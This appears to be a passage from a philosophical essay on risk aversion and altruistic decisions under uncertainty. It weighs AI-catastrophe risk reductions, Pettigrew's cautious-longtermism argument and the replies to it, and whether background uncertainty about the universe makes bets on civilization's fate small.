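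The United States and China acting together are the clearest case. On either of the higher estimates, a verified deal, if used well, would lower the risk by more than ten percentage points. Neither government can make the deal alone, but if a serious American offer raised the chance of a deal by 20 points, it would lower the risk by about 7 points on Kokotajlo's figures and 2.8 points on the concerned experts' baseline. The American government could also start by slowing its own companies. Kokotajlo now favours this because he thinks Chinese developers rely so much on American progress that they would slow down as well. If that gained a year and cut the risk by a tenth, the reduction would be 2 to 5 points.

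The EU's effect depends largely on whether developers change the models they sell everywhere or only the versions they sell in Europe. In the first case, the EU could plausibly remove a few percent of the risk, or around one percentage point. In the second, it would remove much less. Countries that are essential to the chip supply chain have more influence over other countries' developers than the size of their own AI industries suggests, because a verified deal would eventually need them.

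Even on Kokotajlo's view, the White House accord would need to remove a fiftieth of the risk to lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Nobody has shown that it will. It covers most of the leading American developers, so a modest improvement at each of them could achieve that, but the summer's incidents might have led to the same improvement without an accord. Because the accord has no penalty for breaking it and no limit on the speed of AI development, a reduction of a few tenths of a point seems a more reasonable guess.

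Each person who signed "Pacing the Frontier" has far less influence. Suppose the statement raised the chance of a US–China deal by 0.1 percentage points, and the deal would lower the risk of catastrophe by 35 points. The statement then lowered the risk by 0.035 points. Divided equally among 1,200 signatories, that is about a three-in-ten-million chance each of preventing a catastrophe.

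## Is a tiny chance of changing civilization's fate a small bet?

The smallness argument doesn't cover a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe, because premise 2 concerns how far a choice might move the total, not how likely it is to move it. Each signatory of "Pacing the Frontier" might have had roughly a three-in-ten-million chance of preventing one. She will almost certainly make no difference, but if she does, she moves the total by nearly all the value there is. So the argument doesn't show that she can rank that chance by expected value whatever the shape of her valuation.

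### Unlikely is not the same as small

Let A be the world after a catastrophe and B the world without one. If an act moves probability d from A to B and changes nothing else, it raises expected utility by

d·u(B) − d·u(A) = d·[u(B) − u(A)].

The gain is proportional to d, so halving her influence halves the value of the act. But the bracket doesn't contain d. It is the full difference in the curve's height between A and B, which is the same whether her influence is one in ten or one in ten billion.

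The formula also covers the health official's vaccination programme. There d is one half, but A and B are only 1,000 lives apart, and the curve is practically straight over that distance. Shrinking a bet's payoffs makes the penalty for risk negligible in proportion to the gain, but shrinking the *probability* of a payoff leaves that proportion unchanged, because the average payoff and the average squared payoff then fall equally fast.

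The difference can be large. Suppose a world of 8 billion people will very probably be fine, but there is a one-in-a-million chance to prevent a catastrophe that only 1% of them would survive. The table shows how many lives saved for certain would be worth as much as that chance. It also shows the number for a one-in-a-million chance of creating a second world as good as this one.

| Valuation of total good | Preventing the catastrophe | Doubling the world |
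|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7,920 | 8,000 |
| Square root | 14,400 | 6,627 |
| Logarithm | 36,841 | 5,545 |
| Relative risk aversion of 2 | 792,000 | 4,000 |

All four altruists would value an even chance of saving 16,000 people at 8,000 lives, to within a hundredth of a life. Their valuations of the catastrophe bet differ by a factor of 100, although its expected value is almost the same. Caution makes preventing the catastrophe more attractive and doubling the world less attractive, because a concave curve is steepest at the bottom.

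A researcher or donor with a one-in-a-million chance of changing humanity's future therefore can't use the smallness argument to justify ranking that chance against other good works by expected value. She may still be right to rank them that way if she values total good linearly, but she has to defend that valuation directly. Stochastic dominance won't settle the matter either, because, as Tarsney showed, it constrains choices least when they involve tiny chances of enormous gains.

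### A delay that reduces the risk

The valuation matters most when reducing a risk means giving up some value. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and a delay would cut it to 9% but lose 2% of the value of a good future. If a good future is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, going ahead gives a 90% chance of 1, and waiting gives a 91% chance of 0.98.

The second pair of columns divides both the reduction in risk and the loss in value by 1,000, so waiting gives a 90.001% chance of a value of 0.99998.

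| Attitude | Go ahead | Wait | Go ahead (1,000 times smaller) | Wait (1,000 times smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear valuation | **0.900** | 0.892 | **0.900000** | 0.899992 |
| Square root | 0.900 | **0.901** | 0.900000 | **0.900001** |
| Straight valuation, r(p) = p² | 0.810 | **0.812** | 0.810000 | **0.810002** |

The altruist with a linear valuation goes ahead, and the two cautious ones wait. All three would decide the same way if the choice were 1,000 times less important, because waiting would lose only a tiny part of the total, while going ahead would still risk all of it. The two cautious altruists agree about any choice of this form, since squaring the square-root scores gives the risk-weighted ones.

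These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows whether an actual delay would have these effects, and estimates of how much developers and governments can change the risk vary enormously. In return for a one-point cut in the risk, the linear altruist would give up at most 1.1% of a good future, and the other two would give up at most 2.2%. So the three disagree only if waiting would sacrifice between 1.1% and 2.2% of a good future. They would all wait if it sacrificed less and go ahead if it sacrificed more.

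A short delay may well lose less value than either. If a good future would last a billion years at a steady level, 2% of it is 20 million years, and ten years is a hundred-millionth of it. Someone who counts all of those years equally should accept a ten-year delay for a very small reduction in risk, whatever her attitude to risk. The curve matters more to people who think most of the value at stake belongs to the next few generations, because on their view a few years could plausibly be a percent or two of the total.

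More extreme valuations widen the range of disagreement. If a catastrophe would leave 1% of all value, an altruist with a logarithmic valuation would give up about 5% of a good future for the same one-point cut in risk, and one with a relative risk aversion of 2 would give up about 52%.

### When the curve cancels out

A grantmaker who has already decided to work on one particular risk can mostly ignore all this. Suppose she can fund either of two projects that cost the same, and each would move some probability from catastrophe to survival. If one moves d₁ and the other d₂, expected utility ranks them by

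d₁·[u(B) − u(A)] against d₂·[u(B) − u(A)].

The bracket is the same positive number on both sides, so the better project is the one that reduces the probability of catastrophe more. To choose between them, the grantmaker doesn't need to know the curvature of her valuation, or even how bad the catastrophe would be.

She can also take risks with the size of the shift. A speculative project with a 1 in 10 chance of cutting the risk by 1 in 100,000 cuts it by 1 in a million on average, which is twice as good as a project certain to cut it by 1 in 2 million. The altruist who weights probabilities by rank agrees, provided she judges each project by the final chance of survival. Only two totals are possible, and the project that gives the better total a higher probability stochastically dominates the other project.

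The cancellation requires the two projects to move probability between the *same* outcomes. Suppose one project would cut the risk of total loss by one percentage point, and another would cut the risk of a lesser disaster, which leaves half of all value, by 2.5 points. On a linear valuation the second project is better, scoring 0.0125 against 0.0100. On a square-root valuation the second scores about 0.0073 and the first still scores 0.0100, so the first is better. Work on pandemics, nuclear war and AI may differ in this way, since some of the disasters are much easier to recover from than others. The curve also matters when the grantmaker compares any of these projects with malaria nets.

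### Pettigrew's cautious longtermist

So far we have treated survival as a single good outcome, but it could turn out very well or very badly. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* describes a simplified choice with three outcomes: painless extinction within a generation, a trillion happy future lives, or a trillion miserable ones. If the happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad, and extinction counts as zero, a risk-neutral altruist prefers survival whenever the happy future is more likely than the miserable one. A risk-averse altruist with r(p) = p² prefers extinction unless the chance of the happy future, given survival, is above about 71%.

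Pettigrew uses this possibility to challenge *longtermism*, the view that our most urgent priorities concern humanity's long-run future. He grants that the best outcome is the one with the most total happiness, and that a long happy future is much more likely than a long miserable one. But he replaces expected utility theory with Buchak's risk-weighted theory. His model has four futures, measured in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

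| Future | Value | Present chance |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling: long and mediocre, or shorter and happier | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable: the same numbers, in constant suffering | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can leave things as they are, give to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that raises it by the same amount through a peaceful and painless end to humanity. The chances of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion to their present size. By expected value, the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years and the Quiet End Foundation subtracts about as many. A donor with r(p) = p^1.5 ranks the Quiet End Foundation best and the Happy Future Fund worst. Her caution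 isn't extreme, since she would value an even chance of 100 happy lives the same as about 35 happy lives for certain.

The reversal comes from the weights. The Happy Future Fund adds 100 times as much probability to the long happy future as to the long miserable one. But with this r, a small increase in the probability of the very worst outcome counts about 316 times as much as the same increase for a best outcome that has only a 1-in-100,000 chance. The middling future counts slightly in the fund's favour, but not enough to change the result. On the same numbers, she would even prefer certain extinction within a century to the world as it is, which has a 99% chance of a middling future that she considers good.

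Background uncertainty averaged out such weights for the vaccination programme, but it can't here, because the donation affects which world comes about. Making the donation's influence smaller doesn't change the ranking. Pettigrew finds the same one when the donation shifts the chance of extinction by anything from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100.

His second argument extends the conclusion to people who aren't cautious themselves. In his example, eight mountaineers are roped together, and a fall would badly injure them all. The leader must choose between climbing on and turning back without consulting anyone. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and that when a choice might harm people, the attitudes of the cautious ones should get extra weight. So even a bold donor may have to choose as a cautious one would.

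Pettigrew doesn't advise anyone to hasten extinction. He remains agnostic about the conclusion and expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject one of the assumptions.

### Whose attitude to risk?

Two replies concern the second argument. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that respecting people's caution doesn't lead to the rule Pettigrew needs. He returns to the Allais gambles. Under one policy, Afryea gets $1 million for certain and Beom-seok gets a 10% chance of $5 million. Under the other, Afryea gets the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing, and Beom-seok gets an 11% chance of $1 million. Both prefer the first policy. But if a single draw decides both people's prizes, each possible draw produces the same pair of prizes under either policy, though sometimes the two people swap prizes. Anyone who applies risk weights to the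 *total* is therefore indifferent between the policies.

If we owe it to these two people to respect their attitudes, we should choose the policy that each of them prefers. That means calculating each person's risk-weighted prospects and then adding them up, as Mogensen does, whereas Pettigrew adds up welfare first and then applies the weights. Mogensen's method fails for the distant future, because a person who will exist in only some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so her risk-weighted prospects are undefined.

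Pettigrew answered an earlier draft by saying that we need to justify to others only which function r we use, and that morality settles the rest. Mogensen replies that someone concerned only with good outcomes has no reason to let other people's attitudes guide her choice of r. Any ideal of respect strong enough to give her one would also forbid overriding what Afryea and Beom-seok both want. I think Mogensen is right, so a longtermist who cares only about outcomes is free to use her own r.

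Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that the mountaineering example supports Pettigrew's principle. The leader may simply have a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. Under that explanation, a doctor may also perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient is.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also point out that our choices can change which attitudes people will have. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. Or she can wait until her settled thirties and have a different child, who will certainly be satisfied and will grow up risk-loving. The cautious child's attitude would favour having waited, and the risk-loving child's attitude would favour the gamble she turned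 down, so whichever she chooses, she should have chosen the other. Pettigrew can avoid this problem when every population that might exist would reject the risk, but they think that condition is unlikely to hold.

### What a cautious donor should do instead

These replies don't affect a donor who is cautious herself, so Pettigrew's first argument needs a different answer. His ranking holds for any initial chance of extinction, but it depends heavily on the numbers for the long futures. If both long futures were more likely than he assumes, with the happy one still 100 times as likely as the miserable one, the donor with r(p) = p^1.5 would switch to the Happy Future Fund once the chance of the long happy future passed about 1 in 10,000. With r(p) = p², she would switch at about 1 in 100. Many longtermists think a long happy future is far more likely than that.

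The ranking also depends on the happy long future being exactly as good as the miserable one is bad. If art, science and love made the happy future two to three times as good without making the miserable one any worse, the donor with r(p) = p^1.5 would again choose the Happy Future Fund. A slightly more cautious donor, with r(p) = p^1.6, would need it to be eight or nine times as good. Pettigrew finds that the result weakens if both charities spend part of the money on improving the futures that would follow survival.

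The most persuasive reply is that, even on Pettigrew's numbers, the donor has a better option than either charity. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that she could work directly against the things that would make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. Suppose two projects reduce the chance of a miserable future equally, but one replaces it with a chance of a decent future and the other with a chance of extinction. Everyone should prefer the first, however cautious they are. On Pettigrew's figures, the Quiet End Foundation cuts the chance of a long miserable future by 0.001% of its present size. For the donor with r(p) = p^1.5, direct work would be just as good if it cut that chance by only 0.0006% and left the chance of extinction unchanged.

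Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find that risk-weighting has strange implications for waiting. Suppose our civilization and one on a nearby planet will either both become utopias, with a probability of 70%, or both become dystopias, with a probability of 30%. With r(p) = p², this gamble is slightly worse than extinction, so humanity will choose to end itself sooner or later. If it waits, it has a 50% chance of developing the means to end the other civilization too. Someone who thinks the gamble unacceptable should want that chance. But by her own calculation, on a scale where a planet's utopia is worth 100, waiting is worth −15.5 and ending humanity now is worth −2, because the possibility of ending both civilizations takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

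In practice there may be no Quiet End Foundation to support. A voluntary end to humanity would require every couple to avoid having children, even by accident. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh list more realistic routes: runaway climate change, a war fought with nuclear and biological weapons, and a rush towards advanced AI. Any of them could leave survivors in a much worse world, and an AI system might take control of humanity without killing everyone. A cautious donor who funded one of these routes would raise the chance of the future she most wanted to avoid.

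## Is civilization's fate small beside the rest of the universe?

Human extinction would destroy nearly everything an altruist can affect, but that may be a small part of everything that matters. If what matters includes animals that lived long ago and civilizations on other planets, losing humanity's whole future might change the total only slightly. A bet on that future would then be small, and premise 2 of the smallness argument would hold after all.

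*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives a short version of this argument. Some people think there is an upper limit to how valuable a universe can be, so that extra good counts for less as the total approaches it. But on leading cosmological theories, the universe is far larger than the part we can observe and very probably contains a vast number of other civilizations. Our civilization then makes only a tiny difference to the total, and over so small a range, value rises almost linearly with the amount of good.

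We can use Cowen's game to work out how much other value this needs. The game has a 51% chance of doubling Earth's future and a 49% chance of destroying it. Let F be the value of that future, and T the value of the whole universe if the altruist declines. Playing gains 0.02F on average. For someone with a relative risk aversion of γ, the penalty for risk is about ½·F²·γ/T, so she should play if

0.02F ≥ γF²/(2T), or T ≥ 25γF.

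An altruist with a logarithmic valuation should therefore play if there are at least 24 other civilizations as valuable as ours. With a relative risk aversion of 2, she needs 49.

A larger universe doesn't reduce caution under every valuation, though. The curve u(W) = 1 − e^(−W/c) has an upper limit and applies to the whole universe, but someone with this valuation is equally cautious about a given bet however large W is. If c is less than about 25F, she refuses the game in a universe of any size. Forethought's reasoning requires a valuation that makes her less cautious about the same bet as the total grows.

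### Where the uncertainty comes from

Tarsney's version of the rescue relies on our uncertainty about the rest of the universe, not on its size. He describes three sources of that uncertainty.

The rest of the universe includes the past. About 100 billion humans have lived, and more than 10²¹ vertebrates may have. Even estimates of how many mammals and vertebrates are alive today vary by several orders of magnitude, and we can say very little about whether their lives have been good or bad on average.

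We are also uncertain how much value the rest of the universe contains. Tarsney cites an estimate, made with 99% confidence, that the universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the part we can observe. He knows of no cosmologist who has proposed an upper limit. We know even less about how many planets have life, how many beings live on each, and how well they live.

The third source is the outcome of other people's choices. If n similar choices have independent outcomes, the spread of their combined effect grows with the square root of n.

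Cosmology also supports the thick tails that Tarsney's dominance argument needs. If the universe is finite, then on one standard assumption about the curvature of space, the probability density of its volume V falls in proportion to V^(−5/3). The chance that the universe is larger than a given volume therefore falls only by a factor of 100 when that volume increases by a factor of 1,000. Measurements of curvature aren't precise enough to tell one very large universe from another, so they leave this tail almost unchanged.

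Tarsney concludes that the interquartile range of our uncertainty must be at least about a billion lives, "and perhaps very much larger". He calls this a conservative lower bound, and it is wide enough for the smallness argument to apply to ordinary choices, most of which involve far fewer lives. The argument is harder to apply to a bet on civilization, partly because the bet removes one of the three sources of background uncertainty. If humanity may not survive the bet, its later choices are part of what is at stake, so only past lives and other planets are left as background.

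### The factor of 25

How wide must that background be before everyone who avoids dominated options has to play Cowen's game? The answer below is an original calculation, not one of Tarsney's results. It treats F as known and assumes that B, the value the game can't touch, follows a Laplace distribution with scale s. Against such a background, a bet X is dominant exactly when E[e^(−X/s)] ≤ 1. For Cowen's game this becomes

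0.49·e^(F/s) + 0.51·e^(−F/s) ≤ 1.

Write y for e^(F/s) and multiply through by y. The condition is then (y − 1)(0.49y − 0.51) ≤ 0, so y can be at most 51/49, and

s ≥ F / ln(51/49) ≈ 25F.

The same steps work for double-or-nothing bets at other odds.

| Chance of doubling | Smallest scale s | Smallest interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 250F | 347F |
| 51% | 25F | 35F |
| 60% | 2.5F | 3.4F |
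| 75% | 0.9F | 1.3F |
| 90% | 0.5F | 0.6F |

Tarsney's minimum of a billion lives is far too small for this. If F were only the 8 billion people alive today, the background would need an interquartile range of about 280 billion lives. If F is the long happy future in Pettigrew's model, about 10¹⁷ lives of a hundred years each, the range would have to be 3.5 × 10¹⁸ lives. Uncertainty about past vertebrates could make the range that wide, but only if our uncertainty about the average vertebrate's welfare spans at least a three-hundredth of the value of a human life. Uncertainty about past animals is too small if F is the 10⁵² future lives that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested are possible.

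Other civilizations might be large enough to make the fate of ours small by comparison, because if ours could become that large, theirs probably could too. Suppose each has an independent 50% chance of a future worth F, and otherwise achieves nothing. Matching the standard deviation of the Laplace background in the 51% row would then take 5,000 of them. Their combined value would follow a bell curve, whose tails are thin, so the thick tail would have to come from our uncertainty about how many there are. If there is only one civilization in each region the size of our observable universe, the lower estimate of the universe's size implies at least about eight civilizations.

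The requirement is much easier to meet when a bet might save civilization than when it might lose it. In Tarsney's example, an altruist can either save 100 lives for certain or reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in a billion. Avoiding the catastrophe might make 10⁵² future lives possible. He finds that the second option is probably dominant if the interquartile range of the background is well above 10¹¹ lives. The 10⁵² lives don't have to be small beside the background, because the most she can lose by taking the long shot is the 100 lives.

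### Similar choosers elsewhere

*Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson 2022) also appeals to distant civilizations, but uses their choices instead of how much value they contain. The argument starts from *evidential decision theory*, according to which we should judge an option by how likely each outcome is *given that we choose it*.

The usual illustration is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box, or take both that box and another containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor put $1 million in the closed box only if she expected you to take it alone. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it holds the million, so evidential decision theory recommends doing that. *Causal decision theory* counts only what your choice causes. Your choice can't change what is already in the box, so this theory recommends taking both.

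Suppose an altruist can save one person for certain or take a 1-in-37 chance of saving 38. Many other people face similar choices, and if she gambles, this is evidence that some of them gamble too. On the evidential theory, she is choosing between many safe rescues and many gambles. Over 1,000 independent repetitions, the gambles save about 1,027 people on average, and someone who values the total number saved by its square root prefers them. Wilkinson suggests that 1,000 repetitions are also enough for a risk-weighted altruist with r(p) = p², but she would value the gambles at only about 917 lives and would need about 16,500 repetitions to prefer them.

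Wilkinson accepts that some cautious people would still disagree with expected value after any finite number of repetitions, so the argument relies on an infinite universe. If infinitely many people gamble independently, then with probability 1 the result is better than if they all play safe, so anyone who respects dominance must agree with expected value.

The argument makes several assumptions about the world:

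- The universe contains infinitely many agents facing choices with similar stakes and odds, or at least has a reasonable chance of containing them.
- An altruist's choice is evidence about theirs, beyond what she could already infer from her own desires. The evidence can be very weak.
- More agents tend to choose as she does than tend to choose the opposite.
- The results of their choices are independent, or the correlation between them fades to nothing with distance.

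It also assumes that good done far away counts as much as good done nearby, and that we can add the two together. Wilkinson defends the third assumption by induction from the people we know of, most of whom are more like us than opposed to us.

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist should act on evidential decision theory even if she thinks causal decision theory is considerably more likely. More is at stake on the evidential theory, because it takes into account that her choice is evidence about what many others do. This argument is strongest for someone who already values good almost linearly. If she thinks the millionth good deed counts for much less than the first, other people's deeds raise the stakes by less.

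### Should distant value affect a choice on Earth?

Whether an altruist counts other planets hardly matters for ordinary bets, because even her uncertainty about her own village is usually wide compared with the stakes. When the bet is on civilization itself, other planets can determine whether she should accept it. Suppose an altruist with a logarithmic valuation believes that there are 40 civilizations as good as ours, and therefore accepts Cowen's game. If astronomers then convince her that there are only ten, she should refuse it, even though nothing about Earth or the odds has changed.

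Her change of mind is consistent, since she cares about the total and has learned that Earth is a larger part of it. But some moral theories don't use that total. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, notes that on some views we should compare only the part of the world that a choice could influence. Past animals and unreachable planets are then left out of the comparison, so humanity's future is most of what remains, and the game is as large a bet as it first appeared.

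The rescue therefore requires the altruist to care about good everywhere, including places nobody can affect, and still give each extra unit less weight because so much exists already. Someone who values good everywhere linearly accepts the game without the rescue.

### Do other civilizations succeed and fail with ours?

Even 10,000 other civilizations would not make the game acceptable to every cautious altruist if those civilizations' fates were linked to ours. Some facts that will decide our future, such as how hard it is to keep a powerful technology under control, may be the same everywhere. If so, our bet would tend to pay off when the others are also doing well, and the covariance correction for correlated bets doesn't shrink as the number of civilizations grows.

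Even a weak link can reverse the decision. Suppose a friendly universe and a hostile one are equally likely, and the other civilizations have twice as much value in the friendly one. An altruist with a logarithmic valuation is offered the 51% game, with stakes that are tiny beside either total. If the chance of winning is the same in both universes, she should play. If it is 54% in the friendly universe and 48% in the hostile one, she is indifferent, because a gain or loss counts half as much in the friendly universe. If the gap is any wider, she should refuse, even though the overall chance of winning is still 51%.

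Nobody knows how small our civilization's fate is beside the rest of the universe. A danger from the laws of nature would link our fate to that of other civilizations more closely than a danger from human politics would. Links among the other civilizations are less of a problem for the smallness argument, because if they rise and fall together for reasons that don't affect us, the value of the rest of the universe is even more uncertain.

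Shared causes also threaten Wilkinson's argument. Suppose a million civilizations all play the game because they reason alike. If their results are independent, they can expect 1,020,000 futures' worth of value, and the chance of ending up with less than a million is negligible. If one shared fact decides every game, there is a 49% chance that all of them lose everything. Wilkinson replies that the law of large numbers, which makes averages stabilize over many trials, still holds for dependent trials if the correlation fades with distance, and he thinks it does. That is plausible for local luck, but facts about physics or the nature of minds are the same in every galaxy, so the correlation they cause doesn't fade with distance.

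The two rescues also can't both count the same civilizations. Tarsney's background has to be independent of the altruist's choice, but for an evidentialist, a civilization that decides as we do isn't. She can count its value as background or its choice as part of her bet, but not both.

### Diminishing returns within each civilization

A cautious altruist could also apply her curve to each civilization separately and then add up the results. A second Earth would then add less than the first because our civilization already has one, regardless of what exists elsewhere. With a square-root curve, she values Earth's part of Cowen's game at 0.72 and doing nothing at 1. Other planets add the same amount to both, so she refuses the game however large the universe is.

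Forethought compares humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On views of this kind, only what happens inside the bubble counts, however many other bubbles there are. Forethought thinks these views have major problems. One is that people who hold them can end up choosing options that are dominated in total good, as can people who care about the difference they themselves make.

They also need a rule for what counts as one civilization. If a civilization with 100 units of good is worth √100, or 10, the same people divided into two civilizations of 50 units each are worth 14.1. A colony could then make the universe 41% better by breaking off contact, even if nobody's life improved.

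Suffering raises another difficulty. If the altruist subtracts the bad from the good before applying a curve with a low upper limit, a tiny change in the balance can matter far too much. In one of Forethought's examples, a future has a million galaxies of good and a million galaxies of bad, which cancel out. Adding one solar system of happy people takes it from no better than extinction to a mostly great future. If she applies the curve to the good and the bad separately, a future spread across the stars can fall far short of the best possible one because a tiny fraction of it is bad. Neither result proves that the value of a civilization can't have diminishing returns, but anyone who refuses the game because of diminishing returns has to accept one of them.

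### Infinite and undefined totals

Both rescues become harder to state if the universe is infinite, a possibility Tarsney and Wilkinson take seriously. An infinite amount of good and bad has no ordinary total, so a concave valuation has no W to apply to. Wilkinson uses a rule called *Expansionism*, which sums the difference in value between two outcomes within a region around some point, then expands the region. The first outcome is better if its value minus the second's eventually becomes positive and stays positive, whichever point the region starts from.

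If two outcomes differ only on Earth, the rule can rank them without a total. But a cautious altruist then has only the difference to apply her curve to. She no longer needs the smallness argument if she treats that difference linearly, but if she applies her curve to it, she is being cautious about the difference Earth makes and no longer about total good. Tarsney leaves the infinite case largely open, and adds that it is at least as much a problem for expected value as for dominance.

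The expected value of the future can be undefined even when every possible total is finite. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson 2026) describes a future in which humanity spreads into many separate settlements. Each can found new ones or die out, and the expansion of the universe eventually carries them too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. The number of settlements could become enormous, and we don't know whether life in them would be good or bad on average. The probability of extreme totals falls so slowly that the expected value is undefined.

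Any nonzero probability of such a future makes the expected value of the whole future undefined too. Expected value theory then can't even rank eating Sugar Puffs for breakfast against eating Frosties. A valuation that flattens enough for both very good and very bad totals avoids the problem, which gives Wilkinson a new argument for sensitivity to risk. Wilkinson doesn't accept that argument in the end, because a stronger version of expected value theory can also rank these options.

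This problem doesn't affect small independent bets. The health official needs to know only the expected value of her own programme, and dominance doesn't require the total to have an expected value. But Cowen's game multiplies the uncertain future, so the calculation behind the factor of 25, which took F as known, no longer applies. In Wilkinson's model, the chance that the future is better than v is proportional to 1/√v when v is enormous. Doubling the future raises that chance by a factor of only √2, and the player gets the doubled future only 51% of the time, so playing cuts her chance of reaching the very best totals to about 72% of what it was. Unless the rest of the universe has an even thicker upper tail than the future does, playing can't be dominant, however wide the background is.
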